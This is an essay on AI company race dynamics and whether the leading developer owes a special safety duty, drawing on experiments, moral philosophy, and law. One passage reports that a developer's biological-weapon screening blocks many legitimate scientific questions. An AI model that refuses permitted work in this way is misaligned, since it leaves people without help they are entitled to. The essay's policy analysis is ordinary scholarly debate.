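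An athlete's rank often changes several times within one competition, so Genakos and Pagliero could compare the same person in different positions on the same day. This rules out the possibility that athletes who are usually behind are bolder people. In the basic comparison, athletes attempted about 0.9 kg more in sixth place than in first. After correcting for how earlier attempts affect later rank, the researchers estimated the difference at 1.8 kg or more, about half the usual increase between attempts.

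Risk-taking peaked at sixth place and then declined. From about 17th place down, athletes took no more risk than the leader. The largest jumps between neighbouring ranks were from first to second, the line between gold and silver, and from third to fourth, the line between bronze and no medal. Athletes seem to take risks when a good lift could win them something valuable, and to stop when they are too far behind for it to help.

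This suggests that catch-up pressure is strongest for developers just behind the leader, and it fits the model by Stafford and colleagues, in which a follower gambles only if it badly wants to win and has a decent chance. The effect of distance to a prize should carry over to AI, but the specific ranks do not, since a weightlifting final can have more than 17 competitors and the AI frontier has about five. An AI company that expects only the first developer to profit has more reason to gamble than one that can earn a good profit in third place.

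Athletes attempting a given weight were at least 10% more likely to succeed when they were in sixth place than when they were in first, a difference Genakos and Pagliero attribute to psychological pressure. In a 2017 World Economic Forum article, Genakos warned that contests for a single prize can encourage too much risk and lower average performance. It is doubtful that companies falter under pressure as athletes do, but a leader that takes fewer chances can evidently still make more mistakes.

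Fund managers behave similarly. Genakos and Pagliero cite Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) and Chevalier and Ellison (1997), who found that mutual funds with relatively poor results by midyear then made their returns more volatile. This may be a closer parallel to AI than weightlifting, because a fund manager gambles mainly with other people's money, while an athlete who attempts too much weight loses only a lift.

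### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* says in one sentence, without giving evidence, that pressure to catch up with Airbus had led Boeing to hide the aircraft's limitations.

If the claim is right, the case resembles an AI race in three ways. Boeing was close behind one strong rival, the position in which the weightlifters took the most risk. Outsiders could not easily see what the company had left out. The people who died were passengers and crew, whereas in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment only the risk-taker could lose.

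The Boeing case is a reason to take catch-up pressure seriously, but we can't tell from one disaster how much being behind contributed. Boeing might have hidden the same limitations to save money if it had been ahead, and we rarely hear about companies that trail a rival and stay careful. Concealing a known weakness is also different from skipping a test that might have revealed one. And aircraft makers need a regulator's approval before an airliner can carry passengers, so if catch-up pressure was the cause, it led to disaster despite an outside check.

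### Following somebody who goes first

A leader that adopts costly precautions hopes others will follow. Economists study this kind of influence with the public goods game. In a common version, four people receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so a contributor loses 0.6 on each token while the other three gain 1.2 between them. Each person ends up with 32 tokens if everyone gives everything and 20 if nobody gives anything.

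To test leading by example, researchers pick one person at random to contribute first, in view of the others. They call this person the leader, but "first mover" is clearer here, because he or she is not ahead in anything.

*Leading-by-Example* (Eisenkopf and Kölpin, 2021) pooled data from 14 such studies. The published version reports that people gave an average of 37.9% of their tokens in groups without a first mover and 50.7% in groups with one. Among the 11 studies that had both kinds of group, the gain was 11 percentage points after allowing for differences in the rules.

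The gain is not consistent. In four of the 12 comparisons from the 11 studies, groups with a first mover gave less than groups without one. Many of these comparisons had only 10 to 15 groups on each side, so some of the differences could be chance. Still, a leader cannot count on being followed just because its sacrifice is visible.

First movers gave 59.6% and followers 47.8%, or about four fifths as much. *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments* (Eichenseer, 2023), a separate meta-analysis, puts the ratio at 79%. People gave 38% without a first mover, so much of what followers gave was not a response to one. A better measure of influence is how followers' contributions varied with the first mover's. Eisenkopf and Kölpin find that followers gave about 0.7 tokens more for each extra token the first mover gave. Even that may overstate the influence, because first movers also adjust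 to how their followers behaved in earlier rounds.

### What the first mover loses

Because followers match only in part, the first mover ends up with less than they do, which Eisenkopf and Kölpin call the "leader's curse". Applying their average contributions to the four-person game gives the following earnings:

| | Tokens at the end |
|---|---|
| Everyone, without a first mover | 24.5 |
| First mover | 24.3 |
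| Each follower | 26.7 |

In this example, the first mover does about as well as it would have without going first, and nearly all the gains go to the followers. Eichenseer likewise finds that first movers are usually no worse off than the average player in games without a first mover, so going first is a sacrifice only compared with following.

In a race, however, a company's position relative to its rivals is what counts. A company that ends the year slightly richer but behind its rivals may have lost what it cared about most. Nobody in a public goods game can overtake a generous first mover, since the tokens give no advantage in later rounds. The games therefore leave out the main risk an AI leader takes by being cautious, which is that a rival will overtake it.

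Whether going first pays also depends on how many people follow and how closely. An extra token costs the first mover 0.6. If three followers each respond with 0.7 tokens, the first mover gets back 3 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.84 and makes a profit. The first mover would break even if each responded with 0.5. With a single follower who responds with 0.7, the first mover gets back only 0.28 and loses money.

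More followers can make leadership more worthwhile, but each follower tends to respond less in a larger group. Eisenkopf and Kölpin's estimates imply a response of about 0.75 tokens per follower in groups of three and 0.54 in groups of six. The decline is uncertain because few of the studies used groups larger than four. Its direction matches Gan's model, in which restraint spreads less easily as the number of labs grows.

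### How long an example lasts

Contributions usually fall as a game goes on. Eisenkopf and Kölpin estimate a decline of about 1.2 percentage points per round without a first mover and 0.7 with one, although the difference is no longer statistically significant if they leave out one of the studies. First movers earned less than followers but did not cut their contributions faster.

Gächter and Renner (2014), in *Leaders as Role Models for the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, examined why followers follow. They had 96 students play a public goods game for ten rounds in 24 groups, half of which had a first mover, and paid them for correctly guessing what others would contribute. In the first round, the first mover strongly influenced what followers expected of one another, and therefore what they gave. In later rounds, followers put more weight on other followers' past contributions than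 on the first mover's current one. A first mover who started with a small contribution had great difficulty undoing its effect.

This suggests that an AI leader's choices matter most early on, before companies have seen how their other rivals behave. If a leader has spent years releasing models quickly, one cautious release is unlikely to change what everyone expects. First-round choices also predicted later behaviour in the AI race experiment, though less firmly.

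A leader's example has less effect when the leader changes. Eisenkopf and Kölpin found that contributions were 13 to 17 percentage points lower when the role moved from person to person than when one person kept it, and Eichenseer also found rotating leadership less effective. This is a problem for AI, where leads are short. Eichenseer found that leadership works better when players can punish or reward one another, which suggests that customers and governments could help get rivals to follow an example they would otherwise ignore.

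Going first can even reduce what a group achieves. *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* reports a two-person experiment with different payoffs, under which theory predicts that the first person will give little and leave the second to make up the shortfall. Total contributions were lower when people gave in turn than when they gave at the same time. But some second movers punished a stingy first mover by giving less than was in their own interest, so the first mover gained no advantage from going first. Some safety work has this payoff structure. If one company publishes a method that makes every model safer, its rivals have less reason to pay for similar research and may do less of it.

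### From players to companies

In both the race and the public goods games, people respond to what others do, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to companies. Companies have a practical reason to behave the same way, since a precaution weakens their market position less if rivals take it too. The games are a weaker guide to how strongly companies respond. Students playing for tokens do not have shareholders, safety teams or billions of dollars at stake, and a board may be much more calculating than a volunteer who stands to win £2.

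Players also see exactly what the others have chosen, but AI companies cannot see much of their rivals' safety work. A company may fail to copy precautions it cannot see, or cut corners because it wrongly believes that others have.

The games may understate a leader's influence in one respect. The first mover in a standard public goods game knows no more than the followers, so they can't learn from its contribution how valuable the pot is. But the developer with the most capable system may discover a danger before anyone else has a model that could show it. If that developer then accepts a delay that sets it back, its rivals have reason to think the danger is real. A large sacrifice of this kind is more convincing than a warning alone, though rivals still have reason for suspicion because a leader might exaggerate a danger to slow them down.

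## The arguments that being ahead creates a special duty

Every AI developer has a general duty not to put other people in serious danger without good reason. A special duty falls on a particular agent because of something about that agent, as a lifeguard has duties on a beach that other swimmers do not. At least four things about the leader in AI might create one: it can do more about the danger, it gives up less by being cautious, it holds a powerful position in the industry, and it contributes more to the danger. These are reasons for giving the leader what the political philosopher David Miller calls remedial responsibility, the job of improving a bad situation, and they don't imply that it has done anything wrong.

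### Ability and cost

The argument from ability runs as follows:

- Competition among AI developers creates a serious danger, and somebody ought to reduce it.
- Responsibility for reducing a danger should go to agents in proportion to their ability to reduce it.
- The leader is better able to reduce this danger than any other developer.
- Therefore, the leader has more responsibility for reducing it than any other developer.

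Miller examines the second premise, the capacity principle, in "Distributing Responsibilities". The principle seems right when a child is drowning and the strongest swimmer on the beach could save it. But the strongest swimmer may also be the most frightened, so Miller thinks we must weigh how effective each person would be against the burden on them before we can say whose capacity is greatest. Ballivian (2019), in *The Capacity to Aid*, replies that the burden is separate from capacity. If two people could save the child equally well, but one is in a swimsuit and the other in work clothes that the water would ruin, Ballivian thinks they are equally obligated to help.

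Only the leader can test the most capable AI system, because nobody else has it. Reducing the danger from the whole industry is a different task that takes money, staff and political influence. Google has far more money than Anthropic, whichever of them has the better model in a given month. A government can do more than either, since it can bind all developers at once. Williams argues in *Ranking Agents of Justice* that capacity alone is too simple a basis for deciding when a corporation should act, and asks in what order companies and other agents should step in, especially when the state fails in its duty. On this view, the leader's duty to look after the whole industry is partly a substitute for government action.

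A rule based only on ability would also be unfair. A reckless developer with little money could create a danger and leave a careful, rich one to deal with it. In *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, Brooks similarly objects that Miller's theory of what states owe one another may let a state that caused suffering elsewhere escape responsibility for relieving it. Miller does not rely on ability alone, however. Dzah lists six factors in Miller's theory, including capacity, causal responsibility, moral responsibility and benefit.

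The argument from cost is narrower:

- When several agents could take a precaution, the one that would lose least by it has the strongest duty to take it.
- A leader can delay and still be first, while a follower that delays falls further behind.
- Therefore, the leader has the strongest duty to take precautions that cause delay.

The second premise holds only if the lead is long enough. In the autumn of 2026, six weeks could decide who was first, so the leader had little time to spare. A developer in third place might lose less by waiting, because it would still be third afterwards. The leader may also have more customers, so each week without a new product would cost it more money.

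The first premise is most convincing when one rescuer is enough. If two developers are each about to release a dangerous system, the one with more time to spare cannot fulfill the other's duty by being careful itself. Cost can still affect how much extra each should do. Miller's *Global Justice and Climate Change* (2008) proposes a principle of equal sacrifice for cutting emissions, under which all societies that can lift their members out of poverty should bear the same cost per person, measured in lost economic growth. Suppose a month's delay cost the leader 2% of its expected profit and a follower 4%. Equal sacrifice would then require the leader to delay two months for every month the follower delayed, and the difference would shrink as the lead did.

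### Position in the industry

Iris Marion Young developed another argument in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), using sweatshops as a main example. No single shopper, retailer or clothing company intends the bad conditions in garment factories, so looking for one culprit makes little sense. Young argued that everyone who takes part in such a process shares a responsibility to change it, whether or not they are to blame. Applied to AI, her argument becomes:

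- Competition among developers endangers the public, although no developer intends this.
- Everyone who takes part in a process like this shares a responsibility to change it.
- What each participant should do depends on its power, its privilege, its interest and its ability to act with others.
- The leader has more power and privilege than its followers.
- Therefore, the leader should do more than they do.

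The leader has power because rivals respond to its products and investors compare other companies with it. It has privilege because it gains customers, staff and money from a process that puts other people at risk. Its interest is mixed because it would suffer in a disaster but also has the most to lose if the competition changes. A leader with two close rivals can do little about the industry's pace alone, but it can do much more if they act with it.

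Young wrote mainly about people who already suffer deprivation or domination, whereas the worst harms from AI are still risks. Extending her argument to AI seems reasonable, since the public has little say over a danger that a few companies create. A more serious problem is that Young ties responsibility to taking part. Someone who could help stop the exploitation of children surely has a reason to do so even without any connection to the trade. A leading developer that closed its laboratories tomorrow would also still bear some responsibility for a race it had helped to start.

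This kind of responsibility also leaves a lot of freedom. Parents should see that their children learn to swim, but can largely decide how and when. A company with similar freedom could present almost any safety project as its contribution. Zheng (2018) offers a more definite alternative, in which people are responsible for structural injustice through their social roles, such as employer, colleague or citizen. In an AI company, the chief executive sets the release date, the board can overrule it, and the engineers know which tests the company skipped. They keep their responsibilities even if the company loses its lead.

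### Contribution to the danger

The last of the four arguments treats AI developers somewhat like polluters:

- Those who contribute more to a shared danger owe more towards reducing it.
- The leader contributes more than others, both by building the most capable system and by setting a pace that others try to match.
- Therefore, the leader owes more towards reducing the danger.

Jubb, in *Contribution to Collective Harms and Responsibility*, doubts that contributing to a collective harm always creates special responsibilities. Miller's lecture illustrates one difficulty with an example in which ten people crossing a desert load their bags onto a single camel. The first bags do no harm, but the camel collapses when the ninth person adds hers. Miller holds all the travellers equally responsible, because they could foresee the result and the order of loading makes no difference. If an AI race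 is like this, the company that started it owes no more than those that joined.

Miller thinks climate change is different, because early emitters knew little about the effects of greenhouse gases and could not know what later generations would do. He takes the risk to have been common knowledge by about 1985. AI companies can't claim the same ignorance. Amodei writes that he was working on AI's risks as early as 2016, before Anthropic existed.

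Joseph Chan, who commented on Miller's lecture, proposes a different comparison. Two groups use a fallen tree as a bridge, one regularly for trade and the other only to get medical help. When the second group also begins to trade, the groups find that the tree has grown weak. Chan thinks the group that used it more should pay most of the cost of a new bridge. Miller answers that Chan's conclusion assumes each crossing weakened the tree slightly and that the two groups owned it jointly. If the tree would have lasted indefinitely under the original pattern of use, Miller thinks they should share the cost.

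The leader's share of the danger depends on which AI systems create that danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger at any moment depends on the most capable system in existence, so the leader is responsible for all of it. But if any system above a certain level of capability could cause a disaster, every developer above that level contributes to the danger, and the leader may contribute no more than the others.

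Setting the pace is a weaker reason to hold the leader responsible, because its rivals choose to keep up. If one driver speeds and another crashes while racing him, the first bears some responsibility, but the second chose to race. But a company that has pushed its rivals to hurry for a year remains partly responsible for their haste even after one of them overtakes it.

### Dominant firms, large emitters and great powers

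Law and diplomacy already assign extra duties to some powerful agents. In European competition law, a dominant company has "a special responsibility not to allow its conduct to impair genuine undistorted competition", as the Court of Justice put it in *Michelin* (1983). Michelin had argued that a finding of dominance would penalise it for the quality of its products. The Court answered that such a finding was not a criticism, and that the responsibility applied however a company had become dominant. Allendesalazar (2007), in *Can We Finally Say Farewell to the "Special Responsibility" of Dominant Companies?*, describes how courts later used the idea to stop dominant firms from doing things that most of their competitors did, such as offering certain discounts.

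In competition law, a dominant firm's special duty comes from its market power. A discount that is harmless from a small firm can shut out competitors when a dominant firm offers it. Similarly, an AI leader that shortens its tests may put pressure on the whole industry, while a distant follower that does so may go unnoticed. In that case, "our rivals do it too" is a poor defence for the leader. The comparison is limited, however, because a dominant firm can act largely independently of its competitors, and an AI company with rivals a few weeks behind cannot. The aims also differ, since competition law protects rivalry while a safety duty might require rivals to slow down together.

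Allendesalazar, a competition lawyer, thinks "special responsibility" is a slogan that gives companies no guidance. Companies can't tell from it when a discount becomes illegal, for example, and periods that were too long for one company's discount scheme were acceptable in another's. He suggests that, if the idea has any use, the degree of responsibility should depend on the firm's market power and how likely its conduct is to do harm. A special duty in AI needs the same kind of scale, because a company told only to be "especially responsible" still doesn't know whether to test for two weeks or ten.

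Climate law has a scale of duties, at least in outline. Under the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities, all countries have duties, but not the same ones. According to ReliefWeb, the principle recognises that countries differ in their historical contributions to climate change, economic resources and ability to respond. The Paris Agreement also requires each country's plans to become stronger over time and to reflect its "highest possible ambition". The International Court of Justice gave the principle more weight in a unanimous advisory opinion of July 2025. According to the American Society of International Law, the Court held that parties to the agreement must act with due diligence in line with these responsibilities and capabilities. Bansard, of the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, says the principle is key to how the Court assesses whether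 states meet their obligations.

The climate principle is the closest of the three comparisons. Every frontier developer could owe due diligence, with a standard that rises as its systems and resources grow. Historical contribution applies less well to AI, because greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, whereas most of the danger from AI comes from current and future systems. States also negotiated the climate principle among themselves, while AI companies have no comparable agreement on who owes what.

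Great powers claim special responsibilities for peace. The United Nations Charter gives the Security Council primary responsibility for international peace and security, and its five permanent members a veto. Hedley Bull argued in *The Anarchical Society* (1977) that being a great power partly means being recognised by other states as having special rights and duties. The practical reason is that no peace arrangement is likely to work if the strongest states oppose it. A safety agreement among AI developers would also be weak without the leading developer. But the great powers' duties come with privileges, and permanent members have often used the veto to protect themselves and their allies. An AI company that claimed similar responsibilities might also expect privileges, such as greater influence over the rules.

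### Equal duties and short leads

Someone harmed by an AI system has the same complaint whether its developer was leading the field or in third place. This suggests that all developers, including the leader, have the same duty of care.

All developers have the same duty of safety, but that duty can require more work from some than from others. If they must all test their systems in proportion to the danger, the one with the most dangerous system must test most, and a follower whose system is almost as capable must do almost as much. The leader also has less evidence to work from, because a follower can learn from what went wrong with the leader's system, while the first developer to reach a new level of capability has to look for problems that nobody has seen yet.

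If the duty depends on danger rather than rank, short leads are less of a problem. A duty can pass quickly from one person to another, as when one ship's officer relieves another on watch. But some safety work has to come before training, so a developer can't wait until it takes the lead to start. Every company that might soon be first therefore has to prepare as though it will be.

### If somebody else will build it anyway

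A leader might argue that declining to build a dangerous system doesn't protect the public, because a rival will build a similar one a few weeks later.

The leader's release reduces risk only if it replaces a less careful rival's. Suppose the leader's system has a 2% chance of causing a disaster and the rival's has a 3% chance. If the leader's release kept the rival's off the market, the risk would fall from 3% to 2%. If both companies release their systems and the risks are independent, the total risk is about 4.9%, compared with 3% if the leader holds back. AI companies have generally kept releasing models after a rival's launch, so the second calculation is closer to what happens.

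A leader that dismisses the danger of its work because a rival would soon create the same danger must apply that reasoning to the benefits too. Such a rival would probably also soon provide the same medical advances, so the leader can't count them in full as a reason to build.

The fact that somebody else would do the same thing may not settle whether one should do it. The philosopher Bernard Williams (1973) imagined George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but could get a job researching them. If he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take it. Williams thought it far from obvious that George should accept, because people have a particular responsibility for what they themselves do. Any developer, not only the leader, could also use the excuse that others would build the system anyway. If they all did, each would build it because of the others, and nobody would be responsible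 for it.

Amodei defends Anthropic by claiming that a careful company can make the total risk lower than it would be if the company did not exist, because rivals adopt its methods and practices. That could be true even if others would build powerful AI anyway. But the company's influence on its rivals must reduce risk by more than the company increases it by speeding up the race.

### Careful leaders and careless followers

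If only careful companies accept a special duty, they will slow down and careless ones will overtake them. Anthropic's safety policy reflects this worry by making pausing depend on having a significant lead. Several of the formal models also support the worry, since rivals in them do not always slow down when the leader does.

Miller asks a related question about climate agreements. When some countries fail to do their share, should the others do exactly what they agreed to, do more to make up the difference, or do less because the arrangement is no longer fair? For an AI leader, the answer depends on the kind of duty. If rivals ignore an agreement to slow the whole industry, the leader's own slowdown may achieve little, so the leader has good reason to reconsider. But if the leader's system is likely to cause mass deaths, releasing it is unacceptable even when rivals are careless, because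 the people it would endanger have not agreed to bear that risk so that the better company can win.

Between these extremes, a leader has to weigh the danger of rushing against the danger of a rival winning. Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, proposes a demanding test in *Principles for the AGI Race*. He would not accept a significant risk to other people if the expected benefits were only 1.1 times the expected harms, since the estimates could easily be wrong by more than that. A factor of ten might be enough, if the analysis examined the harms as rigorously as the benefits and independent reviewers checked it.

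Those figures are his judgement, but the need for a margin is hard to deny. A company that says it must hurry because its rivals are careless is judging its own carefulness, with billions of dollars depending on the answer. Saunders thinks some Western companies would handle powerful AI more responsibly than others, but that the size of the difference is uncertain and could change. A company can't justify a large extra risk if that difference is small and doubtful.

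### Who gives the leader its authority

In September 2026, Amodei called for developers to slow down enough for safety work to catch up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Amodei was the wrong person to decide how. He accepted that Amodei's concern was probably genuine, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He argued that all of Anthropic's proposals would benefit the company, and that it could revise them whenever they got in its way. Amodei had compared outside evaluators inside AI companies to bank supervisors. Karpf answered that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them, and that without such a requirement the AI industry would end up controlling its monitors.

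The leading developer needs nobody's permission to test its own system thoroughly or delay a release, but it would need some kind of public authority to set the pace for other companies. Similarly, a strong swimmer needs no official position to rescue a child, but can't close the beach without one. Karpf's objection is strong against a self-appointed regulator, but it gives the leader no reason to be less careful with its own products, and he doesn't suggest that it does.

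The leader's conflict of interest also gives it a duty to accept outside control. Saunders argues that decisions about serious risks should have the broadest legitimate authority possible and at least involve people who do not stand to gain money or power. He says that under OpenAI's early Preparedness Framework, the chief executive could overrule the safety group on whether a system was safe enough to deploy. He also criticises Anthropic for successfully lobbying against a new state body in SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, even though that body would have had no power to impose fines.

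Government may not act, however. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, reports that President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Williams's question about who should act when the state fails to then becomes practical. A company may have to set its own limits because nobody else will. It should then treat those limits as temporary and help create an authority whose rules could replace them, even if the company would not have chosen those rules.

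### Racing to the front in order to be responsible

A special duty for leaders can also become an excuse for trying to lead. If the leading company has the most influence over safety, it may seem that a responsible company should take the lead as fast as it can.

Even if the leading developer has a special duty of safety, it doesn't follow that a developer should try to take the lead. Parents have special duties to their children, but nobody is obliged to have children in order to acquire those duties. A duty that comes with a position applies to whoever holds it, and seeking the position needs a separate justification. Amodei denies that his "race to the top" means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he also thinks it works better for the leading company, which gives a developer who shares his view a reason to want to be first.

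Saunders proposes a way to tell a reluctant racer from one that simply wants to win. A company should write down in advance the conditions under which it would stop racing, and have a plan for stopping. One condition would be a lead so large that the company no longer needs to go faster. Another would be a change in its rivals that made their victory less harmful. Once such a condition is met, he suggests, the company could stay in business and shift its effort from building more capable models to making products and improving the reliability of its existing models.

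The company also needs accurate information about how close its rivals are. Saunders points to the Manhattan Project, which many scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned when it became clear that Germany would not, but the project continued. A company that says it is racing only to keep a worse developer from winning should be able to say what would make it slow down.

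### Staying ahead of an authoritarian state

Some people think the leader's first duty is to keep an authoritarian state, usually China, from getting ahead. They argue that the first country to build very powerful AI could gain lasting power over others, and that an authoritarian government would use that power to dominate people. If so, developers in democracies should not be so cautious that they lose the lead. Amodei accepts part of this argument. He writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and supports both safety talks with China and controls on technology exports. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which Alberto quotes, described Amodei's plan as a way to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

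Even if the argument is right, it applies to the lead of democratic countries as a group. OpenAI does not need to beat Anthropic for an American company to be ahead of a Chinese one, so neither company can use the argument to justify cutting corners to beat the other. The group also had some time to spare in late 2026. Amodei himself estimated that its lead over Chinese companies was short but several times longer than a six-week delay. A leader that neglects security can also lose its advantage overnight if a foreign government steals the weights of its best model.

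The conflict would be real if the gap fell to a few weeks. A company would then have to weigh the harm of an authoritarian victory against the chance of losing control of its own system, which could be a disaster whichever country built it. Saunders fears an authoritarian state with dangerous technology, but he is more afraid of a race in which both sides come to depend on AI and cut corners on safety. He also thinks that nobody should race China based on rough guesses, and that governments and companies should first find out how many data centres it is building. Dread of a rival's victory is also a form of enmity, which usually makes a race more dangerous in the formal models.

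The aim of staying ahead can therefore limit how far developers in democracies slow down unilaterally. Staying ahead does not always take priority over safety, and no single company has special authority to decide when it does.

### What the leader and its followers owe

A duty of safety is easier to defend if all frontier developers share it and it grows with the danger of their most capable systems and with their influence over others. The leader will usually owe the most, but a rival a few weeks behind may owe almost the same, because being first on a benchmark creates little duty in itself.

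The duty is easier to defend where it concerns the developer's own system, because the developer creates the danger, knows about it and is best placed to reduce it. A leader should therefore look for new kinds of danger before it relies on a system more capable than any before it, even if it uses the system only internally. Saunders sets a useful standard for the evidence, preferring a safety case that scientists broadly accept, together with practical tests. If a system has been shown to be capable of dangerous behaviour, he thinks patching that behaviour without understanding its cause is not enough, at least where the result could be catastrophic.

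The duty to influence others is less certain, because it depends on whether the leader's efforts work. A leader should try methods that have a reasonable chance of making rivals safer, and change them if they fail. How much it should sacrifice depends on its lead and its resources. A developer six months ahead that spends none of that time on safety has failed in its duty. One that is a week ahead has little extra time for safety work, but it still must not release a system that it has good reason to think is dangerous.

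Followers owe the same care with equally capable systems. They may need less time to find a problem that the leader has already described, but they can't assume that their own model is safe because the leader's model passed its tests. A follower may overtake a leader that has paused if it does so through better research or more computing power rather than by cutting corners. Once it has the more dangerous system, it has the greater duty of care.

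## How the leader's release choices become norms for others

When a developer releases a model, it decides when to release it, who may use it and what it will refuse to do. Rivals can see most of these choices within a day. A choice becomes a norm when companies make it because others expect them to. A leader that can create norms can make followers safer without having authority over them, and Anthropic claims to do this.

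### The race to the top

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei describes several ways a careful company can improve its rivals. They can adopt the safety methods it publishes, and they may have to match its practices to attract good staff. Its detailed risk reports can also help the public oversee the whole industry. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody directs it and much of it happens without anyone saying so. He thinks people underestimate it for that reason. Unstated influence also leaves little evidence, so the claim is hard to check.

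Amodei concedes in the same essay that being ahead also accelerates the field, and that the strategy still works to some extent from behind. He had made a stronger case for leading in October, in a long reply on X to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. In the reply, which thezvi reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he described the strategy as "hugely more effective" for a company at the frontier. One of Calvin's complaints was that Anthropic had commented that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei agreed that the company could have handled that better.

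If safety work is useless from second place, a careful company has to race. If it is only less effective there, the company must weigh the extra influence it would gain by being first against how much it would speed up the race, and both are hard to measure.

### Showing that a precaution is feasible

Once the leader sells a successful product with a precaution in place, it becomes harder for other developers to claim that the precaution is impossible or that customers would not put up with it.

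But the leader also shows everyone a precaution's drawbacks. Anthropic screens requests to its models for anything that could help someone build a biological weapon. According to Amodei's reply to Calvin, the screening blocks so many legitimate questions that biologists joke about it, even after months of work to improve it. Competitors sometimes win customers by advertising more permissive models. Rivals have learned from Anthropic that strict screening is feasible but annoys scientists.

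What is feasible for the leader may also be too expensive for a follower, which has no lead to spend on extra testing.

### Recruits

Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of one of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done it, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

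This is plausible, because AI companies compete for a limited number of good researchers, and a company that keeps losing them over one practice may find it easier to adopt the practice. It should work best for practices that applicants can see, such as publishing safety research, and less well for those they can hardly check, such as giving testers enough time. The only evidence that it works is Amodei's own experience, and he has an interest in the conclusion.

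Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) likes the idea but points out that candidates who want to work at Anthropic have to fit in there, so they may cite the practice whether or not they care about it. Other companies would then overestimate how much it matters to recruits. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

Staff can put pressure on the leader too. Shortly before Amodei's September essay, two employees left Anthropic with public warnings. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon said the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they might not be able to control, and that Jon Benton said AI companies were underinvesting in safety.

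### Customers and the press

Amodei says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, but his reply to Calvin contains some evidence against this. As proof of sacrifice, he lists nine decisions from the past year that he says made AI safer and cost Anthropic money. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the list. One decision was to refuse to sell to companies under Chinese control, even through third countries, and as far as Amodei knows, Anthropic is still the only frontier company with that rule. The list also includes the biological screening.

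Both precautions mainly protect people who are not Anthropic's customers. A bank that buys an AI model cares whether the model leaks the bank's data, so it may reward a developer for better security. It has much less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger make a virus. So we should expect customer demand to spread the precautions that protect customers, but to do little to spread the others.

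Press attention can even attract people who want to misuse a model. After OpenAI warned in 2019 that its GPT-2 model might be misused, its staff found people on online forums discussing how to misuse it. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to the media coverage. The discussions had declined by mid-May, and the people involved showed little technical skill.

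Some critics think warnings are mostly good for business. The blog Tech Trenches argues that each of Anthropic's warnings in 2026 came close to a product launch or a step towards selling shares, though it admits it cannot prove the timing was deliberate. If caution does sell, rivals would have a good reason to copy it, but they would start with the announcement, because that is what buyers see.

### Negligence law

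Courts can turn one company's practice into a standard for others. In American negligence law, someone who causes harm is liable if they took less care than a reasonable person would have. To decide what is reasonable, courts look at what others in the same trade do.

A court can hold a company liable for lacking a safety device that hardly anyone in its trade uses. In March 1928, the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a storm sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their captains missed forecasts that would have sent them into shelter. Hardly any tug owners supplied radios at the time, but one company did, and a good set was cheap and fairly reliable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand ruled against the tugs' owner. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but held that a whole trade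 can be too slow to adopt a useful device, and that courts have the final say on what care is required.

An AI safeguard can matter in court before most developers have adopted it. If the leader has used a safeguard for a year, a rival that left it out and caused harm will struggle to argue that nobody could have been expected to use it. Once most developers adopt the safeguard, it becomes customary, and leaving it out is itself evidence of negligence.

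The argument is weaker for burdensome precautions. A radio cost a tug owner very little, whereas a two-month delay can make an AI company lose its lead, and a court might find it reasonable for the company to refuse the delay. An injured person also has to show that the missing precaution would have prevented the harm, which is difficult if the leader has never publicly explained what its precaution does. Custom can also protect careless companies. A follower that tests as little as the leader can cite the leader's practice in its defence, although after *The T.J. Hooper* this is not a complete defence.

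Amodei wants to keep this kind of liability. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that obeying an AI safety law should not protect them from being sued. If obeying the law were a full defence, a company would have no legal reason to match a leader that did more than the law required. Mowshowitz agrees but adds that liability is not enough on its own, because the incentives are misaligned. One reason is that a company can lose no more than it owns. A disaster that killed one million people would bankrupt any developer, and so would one that killed ten million, so the threat of being sued gives a developer no more reason to prevent the second than the first.

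### When rivals copy the speed as well

Mowshowitz's main criticism of the race to the top is that rivals copy Anthropic's speed as well as its precautions. He thinks the gain in precautions isn't worth the added speed, especially since a company can also raise standards from second place.

Suppose, for illustration, that three companies each have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one of them does is about 27%. A more careful fourth company, with a 5% risk, then joins them. To keep the total risk at 27%, it would have to bring each rival's risk down to about 8.5%. If it gets them down to 8%, the total falls to 26%. But if the added competition then makes the rivals hurry and their risk rises back to 9%, the total is 28%, which is higher than if the careful company had never joined.

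Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic's "top" is still far too low. If the best company's precautions are inadequate, getting everyone to adopt them doesn't help much. A follower might even do less than it would have otherwise, because it can stop once it has matched the leader.

This objection rests on a disagreement about how far developers can reduce AI's risks. Amodei believes they can make the risks very small if they train, test and safeguard their systems well. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards deal with most of the problems of today's systems, but he sees no good argument that the same approach will work for much more powerful ones. Someone who shares Mowshowitz's view could accept all of Amodei's claims about recruits and customers and still reject the strategy.

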